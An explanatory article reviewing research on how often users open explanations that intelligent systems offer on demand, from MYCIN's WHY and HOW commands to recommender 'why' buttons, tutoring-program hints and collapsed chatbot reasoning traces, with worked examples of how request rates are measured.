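# How rarely users open explanations that intelligent systems offer on demand

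## What an on-demand explanation is and how requests are counted

An on-demand explanation is an account of why an intelligent system gave a particular output, shown only when the user asks for it, usually with a click, a tap or a typed command. An automatic explanation appears with the output. Both occur in expert systems (programs that give advice from coded rules and facts, also known as knowledge-based systems), decision support systems (which advise a person who makes the final decision), tutoring programs, chatbots, and recommenders such as social media feeds. Intelligent systems have offered on-demand explanations since the 1970s. Users open few of them, but studies calculate the rate in different ways, and their results sometimes seem to disagree only because they use different denominators.

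*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022) reviewed 58 empirical studies of end users. In most of them, some explanation came with the output and more followed if the user asked; very few relied on requests alone. A low request rate may mean that a short explanation already on the screen was enough, but if the system explains only on request, it means that most outputs went unexplained.

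### Three examples

MYCIN was a program from the 1970s that advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. During a consultation, it printed questions about the patient, each arising from an if-then rule it was trying to apply. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe two commands that the physician could type instead of an answer.

The first was WHY. In their sample consultation, the user types WHY at the program's fifteenth question, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN restates the request in full, because "why" alone could mean several things, and then prints the current goal (finding the category of the organism) and the rule that links the question to it. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The fourth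 depends on the answer about the hospital. If the infection did not begin there, the rule gives "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves up one level and explains that the category is needed to identify the organism.

The HOW command worked in the opposite direction from WHY. The user typed HOW with the number of a condition, and MYCIN printed the grounds for that condition. For the organism's oxygen needs, it cited another rule. For the gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question where the user had supplied that fact. Both commands used a stored record called the history tree, which held every goal the program had pursued and every rule it had tried.

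MYCIN's on-demand explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by the MYCIN group, Edward Shortliffe had added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group saw that an English version would partly justify MYCIN's question to a physician, so they wrote a translator. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added HOW. MYCIN also printed some intermediate conclusions unasked, such as the likely identities of organisms, so it gave automatic explanations as well as on-demand ones.

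Recommender systems usually let users request an explanation from a menu. Sethuraman (2019) announced such a feature for Facebook's News Feed in *Why Am I Seeing This?*. Users opened the drop-down menu in the corner of a post and chose "Why am I seeing this post?" to see which past interactions had most influenced its ranking, along with shortcuts for changing what the feed displayed. Facebook had offered a similar tool for advertisements since 2014. TikTok's version (TikTok, 2022) took two taps, one to open the share panel and one on a question-mark icon labelled "Why this video".

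In chatbots, the on-demand explanation is often a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a language model produces before its answer. Anthropic's *Using extended thinking* describes a layout for the Claude 4 models in which a "Thinking" section sits above the response and the user clicks to expand it. 9to5Google reported a "Show thinking" control in the desktop version of Google's Gemini during its 2.0 generation. Unlike MYCIN's answers, a trace is not a direct printout of the rules that produced the output. The text shown is also not always the original trace. Anthropic at first displayed Claude's raw thought process, but its documentation page for developers, *Thinking*, describes the text they now receive as a summary written by a different model. On the company's newer models, even the summary is absent by default, so the developer of an application that uses Anthropic's developer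 interface has to request it before any user can.

A chatbot can also display such text without a click. In the experiment in *Watching AI Think* (2026), some participants saw a panel with the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before each suggestion. The researchers had prompted a language model to write this text, a sentence or two about the chatbot's values and intentions. Every participant in those conditions was shown the explanation, so the experiment can measure only the effect of exposure, not how often users request explanations.

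### Why designers put explanations behind a request

The most obvious reason to show explanations only on demand is screen space. MYCIN's answer to a single WHY query took more than ten lines to explain one rule. On a phone, a paragraph of reasons under each post would leave little room for the posts.

Keeping explanations in a collapsed panel also avoids distracting users who don't want to read them. Haque and colleagues found that users who receive automatic explanations want them kept to a minimum, to avoid overload. Reasoning traces add to the problem because they are long. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who had to find errors in traces complained that the text was too long, repetitive and hard to form into a coherent picture. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) attributes the burden to readers having to organise the text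 and judge whether it is correct at the same time.

Designers also hide explanations until requested to leave control with the user. In the studies Haque and colleagues reviewed, people using a drawing tool preferred to ask for explanations because they wanted to lead the task rather than receive suggestions, and users of cooking assistants had a similar preference. But for self-driving cars, the review suggests prompt, automatic explanations, because the person in the car has to decide quickly.

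Chatbots have added a technical reason. When a developer leaves out the summary of the model's thinking, the answer starts to arrive sooner because the server sends only an encrypted copy of the thinking.

In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the research on knowledge-based systems. They recommended showing explanations automatically when this can be relatively unobtrusive, and otherwise providing them through hypertext links. They also warned that users will not open an explanation if reaching it takes "too much" effort. Hiding an explanation to reduce clutter therefore also reduces the number of people who see it, and measuring that reduction requires counting how many users open the explanation.

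### Five measures

Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, observed that since MYCIN people had assumed that knowledge-based systems need explanations, without a theory of why users would use them. Their framework separated the factors that lead a user to seek an explanation, such as expertise and agreement with the system, from the consequences. Among the consequences, they distinguished the use of explanations from learning, perceptions and decisions. Later studies do not always make these distinctions, and five measures are especially easy to confuse.

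A *stated wish* is what people say they want. The MYCIN group surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable clinical consultation system. This is evidence of what physicians thought such a system should be able to do, but not of how many would have typed WHY to request an explanation on a busy ward. Ticking a box on a questionnaire takes almost no effort, while reading an explanation takes time away from other work.

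The *request rate* is the number of times users open an explanation, divided by the number of times they could have opened one. The *share of users who ever ask* is the fraction of users who open at least one explanation during a study or given period. Researchers can calculate both from a log of clicks.

*Time spent reading* measures how long a user spends on an explanation once it is open. It is also needed for explanations that appear automatically, since users may not read them. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) compared a new display of reasoning traces with a conventional one in a user study, and reports that participants skimmed the reasoning in the conventional interface. Time is a rough measure, because a user who spends a long time on an explanation may be checking it carefully or may be confused.

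The *effect on the decision* is the change in what users choose that results from having an explanation available. Measuring it requires a comparison with users who had no explanation available, preferably assigned at random. Comparing users who opened explanations with users who did not is a poor substitute, because the two groups probably differed beforehand. Those who opened explanations may be more careful, or may already have doubted the output.

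### One log, several figures

Suppose that 20 users see 50 recommendations each, every one with a "why?" link, and that 12 of the users open 30 explanations in total. The share of users who ever ask is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the request rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. Someone could correctly report from this log that most users opened at least one explanation, or that users left 97% of the explanations unopened.

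The other measures need more than click data. Suppose 16 of the 20 users said in a survey that they want explanations, and 12 of the 30 openings lasted at least two seconds.

| Measure | What the researcher counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated wish | Users who say they want explanations | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Share of users who ever ask | Users with at least one opening | 12 of 20 (60%) |
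| Request rate | Openings per recommendation shown | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Time spent reading | Openings that last two seconds or more | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Effect on the decision | Difference in choices from users without the link | Unknown without a comparison group |

The length of a study also affects the two figures from the click log differently. Suppose every user has a 3% chance of opening each explanation, independently of the others. The probability that a user asks at least once in *n* recommendations is then 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 26% for 10 recommendations, 78% for 50 and nearly 100% for 200. The request rate stays at 3%. The share of users who ever ask is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the period.

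The same formula predicts that about 16 of the twenty users would request an explanation, but only 12 did in the log. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that requests cluster among certain users, as they often do in data of this kind. The totals don't show how strong the clustering is. Twelve users might have opened two or three explanations each, or one might have opened 19 and the other eleven one each, and both patterns give 60% and 3%.

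One trait that might separate the enthusiast from the others is Need for Cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire in which people rate how well statements describe them, such as that they prefer complex problems to simple ones. A very capable person can score low, because the questionnaire doesn't measure ability.

The request rate also depends on the denominator. If only 400 of the 1,000 recommendations had carried a link, the same 30 openings would give a rate of 7.5%. Calculating a rate is even harder for dialogue systems, because one request can lead to another. In the MYCIN sample, the user makes four requests at a single question, two WHYs and two HOWs, which would be a rate of 400% if the question were the occasion. A researcher can avoid this by counting occasions with at least one request. A published figure, such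 as the 7% from a diary study discussed in the next section, is hard to compare with others without knowing its denominator.

A low request rate also reduces the average effect of explanations on decisions. If one opened explanation in ten changes the user's choice, a 3% request rate means changed choices in 0.3% of recommendations. Researchers who average over all recommendations would need a very large sample to detect that, and could easily conclude that explanations make no difference even though they helped some of the people who opened them.

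The dilution matters most when the system is wrong. Overreliance means accepting a system's wrong outputs, and researchers measure it as the proportion of wrong outputs that users accept. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 recommendations were bad. If requests were spread evenly, users would open the explanation for three of them and not for the other 97, however clearly those explanations might have exposed the fault. Requests may not be spread evenly, though. Research on why users of expert systems ask for explanations suggests that odd-looking outputs prompt more requests.

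### How a laboratory can raise the count

Much of the evidence on requests comes from laboratory and paid online studies, and several features of these settings can raise the count.

Novelty can raise the request rate in a short study, because participants may press an unfamiliar button to find out what it does. If everyone presses it once and never again, the request rate is 10% over a session of 10 recommendations, 2% over a session of 50, and close to zero over a year of daily use. A short first session therefore doesn't show how often people request explanations once the button is familiar.

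Being observed can also lead people to request explanations. Mao and Benbasat (2000), in *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems*, studied people using a financial analysis system in a laboratory and analysed what they said aloud as they worked. This method is good for finding out why people request explanations. But a person who has to keep talking in front of a researcher, unlike someone scrolling through a feed at home, has a reason to look thorough and can open an explanation to have something to talk about.

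Payment affects people's incentive to read explanations. For the user studies in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), the researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, at $12 an hour. Someone paid by the hour loses little by reading a reasoning trace, while an office worker who reads one delays their own task. But a participant paid a flat fee per task earns more per minute by skipping the explanations.

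Low stakes can also lower the count, since participants who will never act on the advice have less reason to question it. Short, supervised sessions probably raise the count overall, but the size of this bias is uncertain. To measure it, a researcher would have to give similar users the same interface in both settings and compare the logs.

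## How often users ask

Estimates of how often users ask for explanations range from 7% to 80%. In a diary study of everyday software, people wanted an explanation in 7% of entries. In a laboratory study of a tutoring program, 80% of participants opened at least one explanation. Neither figure is a request rate, but one can be calculated from the tutoring study's data. It is about 60%, so the difference in measures explains only part of the gap.

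### Everyday software

Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied intelligent systems that the public already used and whose mistakes had only minor consequences for users. One example is Google Suggest, which completes a search as the user types. In interviews with 21 people, the researchers found that users can sometimes understand such systems without an explanation and tend to expect reading one to take more effort than it is worth. Fourteen people then took part in a two-week diary study and wanted an explanation in 7% of their entries.

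The 7% figure measures stated wishes for an explanation rather than clicks. The request rate for the same software would probably be lower, because asking takes more effort than wishing, although a new "why?" link might raise it for a while.

The sample is also small. If all fourteen people wrote the same number of entries, one person who wanted an explanation every time could account for the whole 7%.

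The figures are much higher when people are asked about their general attitudes to explanations. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) cites a movie recommender whose explanations 86% of users liked having. It also cites a program that suggested ways to customise its interface, where 60% of users appreciated the explanations and others found them unnecessary or common sense. Someone can like having explanations available and still not want one for a particular search suggestion.

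### A tutoring program

An experiment by Conati and colleagues provides the main evidence that users sometimes ask for explanations frequently. It used a tutoring program called the ACSP applet, which teaches university students an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems. In these problems, every variable must get a value without breaking the rules that connect the variables. One example is scheduling exams so that no student has two at once. The algorithm removes values that cannot satisfy a rule, and students use buttons in the applet to carry out its steps on a diagram.

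The applet also gives hints about how to study. Its designers had analysed logs from 110 earlier users and found patterns that distinguished those who learned more from those who learned less. The group that learned less, for instance, typically used the Reset button often. After every action, the applet compares the student's behaviour with these patterns. If the student resembles the lower-learning group, the applet shows a single hint, such as a recommendation to use Reset less. The student then has 40 actions to change their behaviour before the hint can return in a stronger form.

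A button beside each hint is labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?". Clicking it opens a window with three tabs. The first tab explains in general terms how the applet classifies students and names the action that led to the hint. Another explains why the applet predicts that the student will learn less, and the remaining one explains where the rules come from. Other buttons show the calculations. In one example, the student's actions match rules with a combined weight of 432 out of 1,383 for the lower-learning group, which gives a score of 0.313, and match none of the rules for the higher-learning group.

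The researchers recruited 72 people on campus for sessions of two and a half to three hours and paid them $30. They showed participants in the explanation group how to open the window and told them it was optional. Twenty-five of the 72 had no hints to ask about because the applet classified them as not needing help. That left 30 participants with the button and 17 in a control group who received hints without it.

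Of the 30 users, 24 (80%) opened an explanation at least once. They opened their first one at the first or second hint. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% figure is wide, from about 63% to 90%.

The 24 participants who opened at least one explanation did so for 75% of their hints on average. This figure overstates the request rate because it omits the six people who never asked and because participants received only 2.6 hints on average. Anyone among the 24 who received one hint must have opened its explanation and so counts as 100%, and anyone who received two counts as at least 50%. If everyone received two hints and had a 50% chance of opening each explanation, a quarter would open neither, half would open one and a quarter would open both. Leaving out those who opened neither would give an average of 67%, although the true rate is 50%.

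Counting the six as zeros lowers the average for all 30 participants to 60%, which is a better figure to compare with other systems. Because this figure averages individual rates, a participant who received one hint counts as much as the one who received eleven. Dividing all openings by all hints could give a higher or lower result.

#### The six who never asked

The six users who never opened an explanation had few chances to do so. They received between one and three hints each, 1.5 on average, which is possible only if four of them received a single hint. Some might have opened one in a longer session.

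When the researchers asked the six for their reasons, three said the hint was clear enough without an explanation. Another did not need the hint to finish the task, and one preferred to "just skip and continue my job". Only the last judged the explanation itself, and that person had not seen it but assumed it would be as useless as the hint. Nobody said they had overlooked the button.

Conati and colleagues compared the 24 participants who opened explanations with the 17 controls. The 24 trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and were keener to have them again, but they did not learn significantly more. The comparison leaves out the six participants who never opened an explanation, half of whom had no use for the hints. The control group probably contained similar people, but the researchers could not identify and exclude them because the controls had no explanation button. Some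 of the difference in opinion may therefore come from excluding sceptics from only one group.

#### How far the others went

Students who opened the window looked at about three pages each time, and they viewed pages less often the more clicks it took to reach them. The general page and the page on the student's own classification, one and two clicks away, accounted for about two thirds of page views. The tab on where the rules come from accounted for most of the rest. Two pages of calculations, three clicks away, got few views, and nobody opened the page four clicks away, which explained how the applet ranks its hints.

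The extra clicks may not be the only reason students opened the deeper pages less often than the tabs. The deeper pages all explained how the applet calculates something, while the tabs explained why it had given the hint, and students in an earlier pilot had also asked for "why" explanations more often than "how" explanations. Every page had an "I would have liked to know more" button, but only one participant used it.

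Attention to explanations also varied widely. An eye tracker recorded participants looking at them for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint received, with a range from under a second to 140 seconds. Need for Cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, accounted for about 28% of the variation among the 24 participants, and those who scored higher looked for longer. The researchers tested eleven traits and abilities, so one or two might appear to matter by chance, but earlier work on music recommendations had given them reason to expect this one.

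More requests would not necessarily have helped everyone. Participants low in conscientiousness tended to learn more with explanations than without, and highly conscientious ones tended to learn less. This result is weaker than the one for Need for Cognition. Even if none of the eleven characteristics affected whether explanations help learning, eleven independent tests would have a 43% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result at the usual threshold.

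#### The pilot

*Exploring the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Putnam and Conati, 2019) describes the pilot for this experiment. The eight students analysed received an average of 8.5 hints each and used an "Explain hint" button on 51% of them. The button opened a form where students could say what kind of explanation, if any, they would have liked. It did not show them an explanation.

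The researchers had asked students to look at the feature at least once, which raises the count. Eight students with 8.5 hints each had 68 hints in total, and 51% of 68 is about 35. Subtracting one required use per student from both numbers leaves 27 out of 60, or 45%.

The count may also be too low. Putnam and Conati caution that students may have wanted explanations for some of the other 49% of hints, but not pressed the button because they did not want to give feedback twice or had learned that it explained nothing. But students who pressed the button did not always want an explanation. In 21 of the 44 answers to the form that Conati and colleagues report, students asked why the applet had given the hint; in 14, they asked how it had chosen the hint; and in six, they said that no explanation was needed.

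In a questionnaire after the pilot, the students rated their wish to know why the system gives hints at 4.4 out of 5 on average, and their wish to know how at 3.9. Yet they had used the button on only half of the hints.

### Recommenders

A recommender can give users many more chances to ask than a tutoring program does, and a bad song wastes only a few seconds. *To Explain or not to Explain* (Millecamp, Htun and colleagues, 2019) describes a music recommender built on Spotify's data, with a "Why" button for each song. The user chooses an artist and sets six sliders for qualities such as tempo and danceability, and the program lists ten songs at a time. Clicking "Why" opens a bar chart that compares the song with the slider settings.

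The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and earned $2. Each collected 15 songs with this version, which gave them at least 15 chances to press "Why", and another 15 with a version that had no explanations. Most finished within half an hour. The software logged every press, but Millecamp and colleagues report no total, so readers cannot calculate a request rate.

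Indirect evidence suggests that people used the button. Participants played fewer songs per minute in the version with explanations, perhaps because the charts helped them judge a song without listening to it, or because reading the charts took time. Eight participants with a lower Need for Cognition said the explanations were the most useful part of the interface.

Others saw no point in opening the explanation. One wrote that the reasons for the recommendations were "obvious enough" after changing the settings. That is fair for this interface, because the sliders already show half of what the bar chart contains, and the chart adds only the song's own values. In the tutoring study, three of the six participants who did not open the explanation similarly said that the hint was clear by itself. A designer who makes a system's behaviour easier to see can expect fewer requests for explanations,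 and a low count would then be a good sign.

The researchers removed 34 of the 105 people who completed the study because their answers to check questions were inconsistent. People who rush through a questionnaire probably also skip explanations, so even if the study had published a request rate for the remaining 71, it would probably have overstated how often the full group asked.

Instructions can distort a count far more than this. In *On the Use of Feature-based Collaborative Explanations*, Naveed, Loepp and Ziegler (2020) tested two versions of a camera recommender with 20 students. According to the logs for one version, every participant explored the explanations. But the researchers had asked them to look at each recommended camera and its explanation, so the 100% rate reflects compliance with that request.

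*Do Users Appreciate Explanations of Recommendations?* (2021), an online study of a movie recommender, found that users want to see explanations when the recommended items do not satisfy them. This too is a stated wish, but if users act on it, a recommender that improves will get fewer requests for explanations even if the explanations stay the same. A company that compared request rates before and after the improvement could wrongly conclude that its explanations had become less useful.

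### Reasoning traces

Chatbots that keep the reasoning trace in a collapsed panel could supply much larger counts, because every answer is an opportunity to open one.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), the researchers decided whether participants saw no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. In one phase, participants had relevant information that the AI lacked, and the researchers told them so. Participants' final decisions still agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning (81.3% with the brief version and 81.7% with the extensive one) than when they saw none (77.3%).

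If the reasoning were in a collapsed panel that only 10% of users opened, and those users reacted as these participants did, extensive reasoning would raise average agreement by about 0.4 percentage points instead of 4.4.

The user study in *Interactive Reasoning* gives some idea of how often people use an optional feature. Participants could edit a model's reasoning, shown as a tree, while the model was still producing it. One had "always been wanting to edit the reasoning chain", while others did not think they needed to see the steps at all. Participants rarely edited the tree unless prompted for feedback. Editing takes more work than opening an explanation, so the two rates could differ a great deal, but one participant said that editing was very easy and that they still seldom wanted to do it.

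Neither experiment counted how often people open a collapsed trace. That requires a log from a chatbot whose users can leave the panel closed.

### Comparing the rates

The table groups the figures by measure. The 60% is a calculation from the published averages.

| Measure | Study and system | Users and period | How they asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated wish | Bunt and colleagues, everyday software | 14 people, two weeks | Diary entry | 7% of entries |
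| Share of users who ever ask | Conati and colleagues, tutoring hints | 30 participants, one session | One click, optional | 80% |
| Share of users who ever ask | Naveed and colleagues, camera recommender | 20 students, one session | Clicks, on instruction | 100% |
| Request rate, averaged over users | Conati and colleagues, tutoring hints | The 24 participants who asked at least once | One click, optional | 75% |
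| Request rate, averaged over users | Conati and colleagues, tutoring hints | All 30 participants | One click, optional | 60% |
| Request rate | Putnam and Conati, tutoring hints | 8 students, one session | One click to a form, compulsory once | 51% of hints |
| Request rate | Millecamp and colleagues, music recommender | 71 paid online participants, one session | One click per song, optional | No total published |

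The most comparable figures are the 60% from the tutoring experiment and the 51% from its pilot (45% without the compulsory uses), because both come from the same applet and a button that takes one click. Students in the pilot received more than three times as many hints, so the lower rate could be due to the novelty wearing off. But they also had a good reason to stop pressing an empty button, and with eight students the difference could easily be chance.

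The gap between the tutoring experiment and the diaries is much larger, and the number of chances to open an explanation is probably a major cause. A user who opens two explanations has a request rate of 67% over three hints, but only 4% over 50 song recommendations. If people have limited time and curiosity for explanations, the rate will fall as outputs become more frequent, and everyday software produces outputs all the time.

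Novelty probably raised the tutoring figure as well. The researchers had just shown participants how to open the explanations, and those who ever opened one first did so at the first or second hint, as people trying out a new button would. Participants received 2.6 hints on average, so the session ended before most of them could get used to the button. The diary study ran for two weeks with software that the public already used, so novelty probably had much less effect on its figure.

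The stakes and the content of the outputs also differed. An unhelpful search suggestion does users no harm, because they can keep typing. A hint in the applet interrupts the student and amounts to a criticism. In one example, students read that they have used the Reset button excessively, which gives them an obvious reason to ask why. Students who opened the window could then learn that the program had predicted they would do worse than others. A tutoring program that praised students instead might get fewer requests for explanations, even with the same button and the same consequences for learning.

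None of these studies varied the stakes while keeping the interface and the number of outputs the same, so they cannot show how much of the gap is due to stakes. For software that people use every day, the 7% figure is the better guide despite its tiny sample, because it is the only one in the table from daily use. The tutoring figures are more relevant to systems that produce a few personal judgements, such as an assessment of a student's work or a decision on an application.

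## Noticing that something needs explaining

People mostly ask for an explanation when an output surprises them. Request rates are low partly because systems usually do what people expect. Requests are also an unreliable guide to errors, because people may ask about a correct output that surprises them and not question a wrong one that looks normal.

### From expectation to request

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes a user who tells a kitchen robot to load the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, so the user expects it to go there first, but it goes to the dishwasher and opens it. A robot that cannot open the door while holding cups has a good reason to do this, even though it looks like a mistake.

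If the robot had a "why?" button, the user would arrive at it in four steps:

1. The user forms an expectation of what the robot will do.
2. The user compares the expectation with what the robot does.
3. The user perceives a gap between the two.
4. The user asks, if the gap seems large enough to be worth the trouble.

The same idea appears in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), which lists surprise and violated expectations among the states that trigger a need for explanation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning systems that work with people, starts from the observation that people ask for reasons when someone's behaviour does not fit their mental model of that person. They ask less as the model improves, and they also ask less of people they trust, even when the behaviour puzzles them. A falling request rate could therefore come from users who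 have learned how a system works or from users who have stopped checking it, and a click log looks the same in both cases.

A user's expectations come mainly from their knowledge of the subject and the system's usual behaviour. Participants in *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) mentioned 43 times that a system event had made them need an explanation, most often because the software had behaved differently from usual, for example by taking unusually long to load. Users can notice such a change without knowing the subject. But a system that makes the same mistake every time is behaving as usual, so only a user who knows the subject has a chance of noticing the mistake.

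### Requests in expert systems

This account of why people request explanations comes largely from research on expert systems. Mao and Benbasat found in think-aloud recordings that people requested explanations when perceived anomalies made the output hard to understand. A perceived anomaly is an output that differs from what the user expected, whether or not the system has made a mistake.

They also found that novices and experienced professionals differed in how much they used explanations and what they used them for. Mao (1995), *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*, gives more detail on what is probably the same experiment. Twenty-six professionals and 29 accounting students used an expert system to work on a realistic financial analysis problem. For each conclusion, such systems can offer a How explanation (how the program reached it), a Why explanation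 (why it matters) and a Strategic explanation (how it relates to other conclusions and the overall goal). The professionals asked for a much higher percentage of How explanations than the students, and lower percentages of the other two. They may have already understood why a conclusion mattered and wanted to check how the system had reached it.

Some participants used a version with hypertext links to "deep" explanations, which cover general knowledge of the subject. Others had the same information in conventional text. The links led both professionals and students to open more of the deep explanations. Some users of the conventional version had probably noticed that they did not understand something but did not ask for an explanation.

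Users may also want an explanation when nothing has surprised them. In their 1999 review, Gregor and Benbasat identified three occasions on which explanations matter to users: when they perceive an anomaly, want to learn, or need a specific piece of knowledge to take part in solving the problem. Someone who wants to learn financial analysis may open the explanation of a rating that seems reasonable. Someone filling in a retirement plan may have to find out what "moderate risk" means before choosing it.

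Gregor (2001), in *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving*, studied tasks that create this need for specific knowledge. The 41 participants used a working system for personal financial planning. Some problems required cooperation, with both the person and the program contributing to the procedures, constraints and strategies. Participants used explanations more on these problems. The increase was greater among those who had explored the explanations more fully in an earlier, guided stage. They may have remembered what the explanations contained, or they may simply like explanations.

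Participants who used explanations more often also solved the problems better, though this may be because good problem solvers ask more questions. The effect of cooperation suggests that people ask more when they need an answer to continue. When a program delivers a finished recommendation, users no longer have this reason to ask, and the remaining reasons are surprise and curiosity.

### How large the gap must be

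The survey by Wang and colleagues measured the link between surprise and wanting an explanation. Thirty-three students, researchers and academic staff read descriptions of kitchen tasks in which a robot did something they were unlikely to expect. For each one, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they would like the robot to explain itself. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

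If the surprise ratings were coded from 1 to 5, the statistical model predicts that 42% of people who are not at all surprised would want an explanation, compared with 71% at the next level and 89% at the middle of the scale. The 42% is high for people who noticed nothing odd, but it reflects what people said they wanted, not whether they opened an explanation. The real uncertainty is probably greater than the interval suggests, because the 120 answers came from 33 people and one person's answers tend to be similar.

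Participants' ratings of possible explanations also fit the four steps. Explanations that named the key circumstances behind the robot's action scored 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, while those that named only the action or the overall goal scored about 1.5 and 1.6. The user can already see that the robot has opened the dishwasher, so an explanation helps by supplying the fact the user was missing.

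Requests can also fall when the gap is very large. Dhaliwal (1993), in *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, had 80 novices and experts make financial judgements with an expert system. They used the fewest explanations when they agreed with it very strongly or hardly at all. Users who agree very strongly have little that needs explaining, while those who hardly agree may decide that the program is no good and stop reading.

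In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how people without technical training want AI to explain itself, most participants said they would question a prediction that contradicted their own view. But some said that if they were confident in their own judgement, they would lose trust in the system and not look at its explanation, presumably because they would not expect it to change their minds.

Dhaliwal's result has another possible explanation if Dhaliwal measured agreement after people had used the system. Explanations can persuade, so people who opened none would have been more likely to keep disagreeing. Low agreement would then be partly a result of not opening explanations rather than its cause.

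The robot survey could not have found a similar fall in demand at the top of the scale, because its statistical model only allows demand to move in one direction as surprise rises. Surprise also differs from disagreement. Someone astonished by a robot may have no opinion about what it should have done, while someone who strongly disagrees with a loan assessment already has an alternative in mind. The two studies are compatible if people ask for explanations most when an output is surprising enough to notice and credible enough to take seriously.

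### Where the sequence fails

Many people consult a system because they do not know the answer, so they have no expectation to compare with its output. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) examined how people with different levels of knowledge used an AI assistant while taking a test. Novices and intermediate users mainly turned to it when they were unsure of an answer or a question, while experts mainly used it as a sanity check. Non-experts often failed to recognise hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact.

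Novices in that study asked the assistant more questions than experts did, often copying the test question almost word for word, so they were willing to ask for answers. But someone who sees nothing wrong with an answer is less likely to think of asking for the reasons behind it.

Even a user with relevant knowledge may not use it to predict what the system should recommend. If a program displays its recommendation first, a busy user can judge whether it sounds reasonable without working out what it should have been. The user will still notice a wildly wrong recommendation but may miss one that is moderately wrong.

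The comparison can also fail because the error looks like a correct answer. If a program overstates a firm's profits by 10%, its assessment has the same format and confident wording as an accurate one. The user would have to know the right figure, or at least a narrow range for it, to notice the error.

A user who does see a gap may still not think it worth asking about, especially if they trust the system. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues that non-experts who generally trust their household robot will ask for an explanation mainly when its behaviour surprises them. If so, they will rarely ask as a routine check, and they are also the least able to recognise a subtle mistake.

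Finally, the user has to know that an explanation is available. In their tutoring study, Conati and colleagues made sure of this by showing participants the button in advance. Without such help, some people overlook it, as in a study described in the later section on interface changes. In a click log, a user who wanted an explanation but never saw the button looks the same as one who had no questions.

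### Surprise is a poor detector of errors

Most surprising outputs can be correct, even if wrong outputs are more likely to surprise users, because correct outputs are more common. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and a user finds 40% of the wrong ones surprising but only 10% of the correct ones. The user is then surprised by 20 wrong recommendations and 95 correct ones. If the user asks about every surprise, 83% of the requests are about correct recommendations.

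These requests can still be worthwhile, because the user may learn something or accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected. The user of the kitchen robot, for instance, might have stopped it from doing the job properly. But a company could not use the number of requests to measure how often its system is wrong.

Wang and colleagues also turned surprise into a rule for when a robot should explain itself. For every action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that the user expects next. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. A robot that starts with empty lists therefore explains each sequence of two actions only the first time. This avoids annoying the user with repeated explanations, but it also means that a robot that keeps making a mistake, such as putting wooden spoons in the dishwasher, would explain it only once.

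People's own expectations probably adapt in a similar way. Someone who has seen a program give the same poor advice twenty times may come to see it as normal. Frequent use should therefore reduce requests for explanations of a system's consistent errors as well as its correct outputs.

### Two bad loan recommendations

Much of the expert-system research used a commercial loan application. Suppose a furniture maker with annual sales of $2 million applies for a loan that the bank should refuse. In one case, the program misreads the units in the accounts and recommends lending $40 million. In another, it recommends lending $400,000 and rates the firm's liquidity, its ability to pay bills due soon, at 8 out of 10.

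The rating of 8 comes from a rule that divides the firm's current assets, $1.2 million, by the $600,000 it must pay within a year, giving a ratio of 2.0. That looks comfortable, but $900,000 of the assets is unsold furniture that nobody wants. Without it, the firm has $300,000 to cover $600,000 of bills, a ratio of 0.5.

| Recommendation | User | Expectation | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Novice | A loan in proportion to sales | Rejects it or asks why |
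| $40 million | Expert | A loan in proportion to sales | Rejects it without asking |
| $400,000 | Novice | Nothing definite | Accepts it, perhaps after looking up a term |
| $400,000 | Expert who studied the accounts first | Liquidity of about 3 out of 10 | Asks how the program arrived at 8 |
| $400,000 | Expert who read the recommendation first | Nothing definite | May accept it |

Either user can see that the $40 million recommendation is ridiculous without opening an explanation. A novice may still ask for one, out of curiosity or from a suspicion that banking has rules they do not know. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* warns that reliance can collapse when an AI fails in a way no human would, so the main effect of the recommendation may be that both users trust the program less.

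The explanation is more useful for the $400,000 recommendation, but the novice has little reason to open it. The novice might click on "liquidity" and get an accurate definition that does not mention the furniture. A How explanation would show the calculation, but a novice who does not know that stock can be unsaleable would see that the division is correct and might become more confident.

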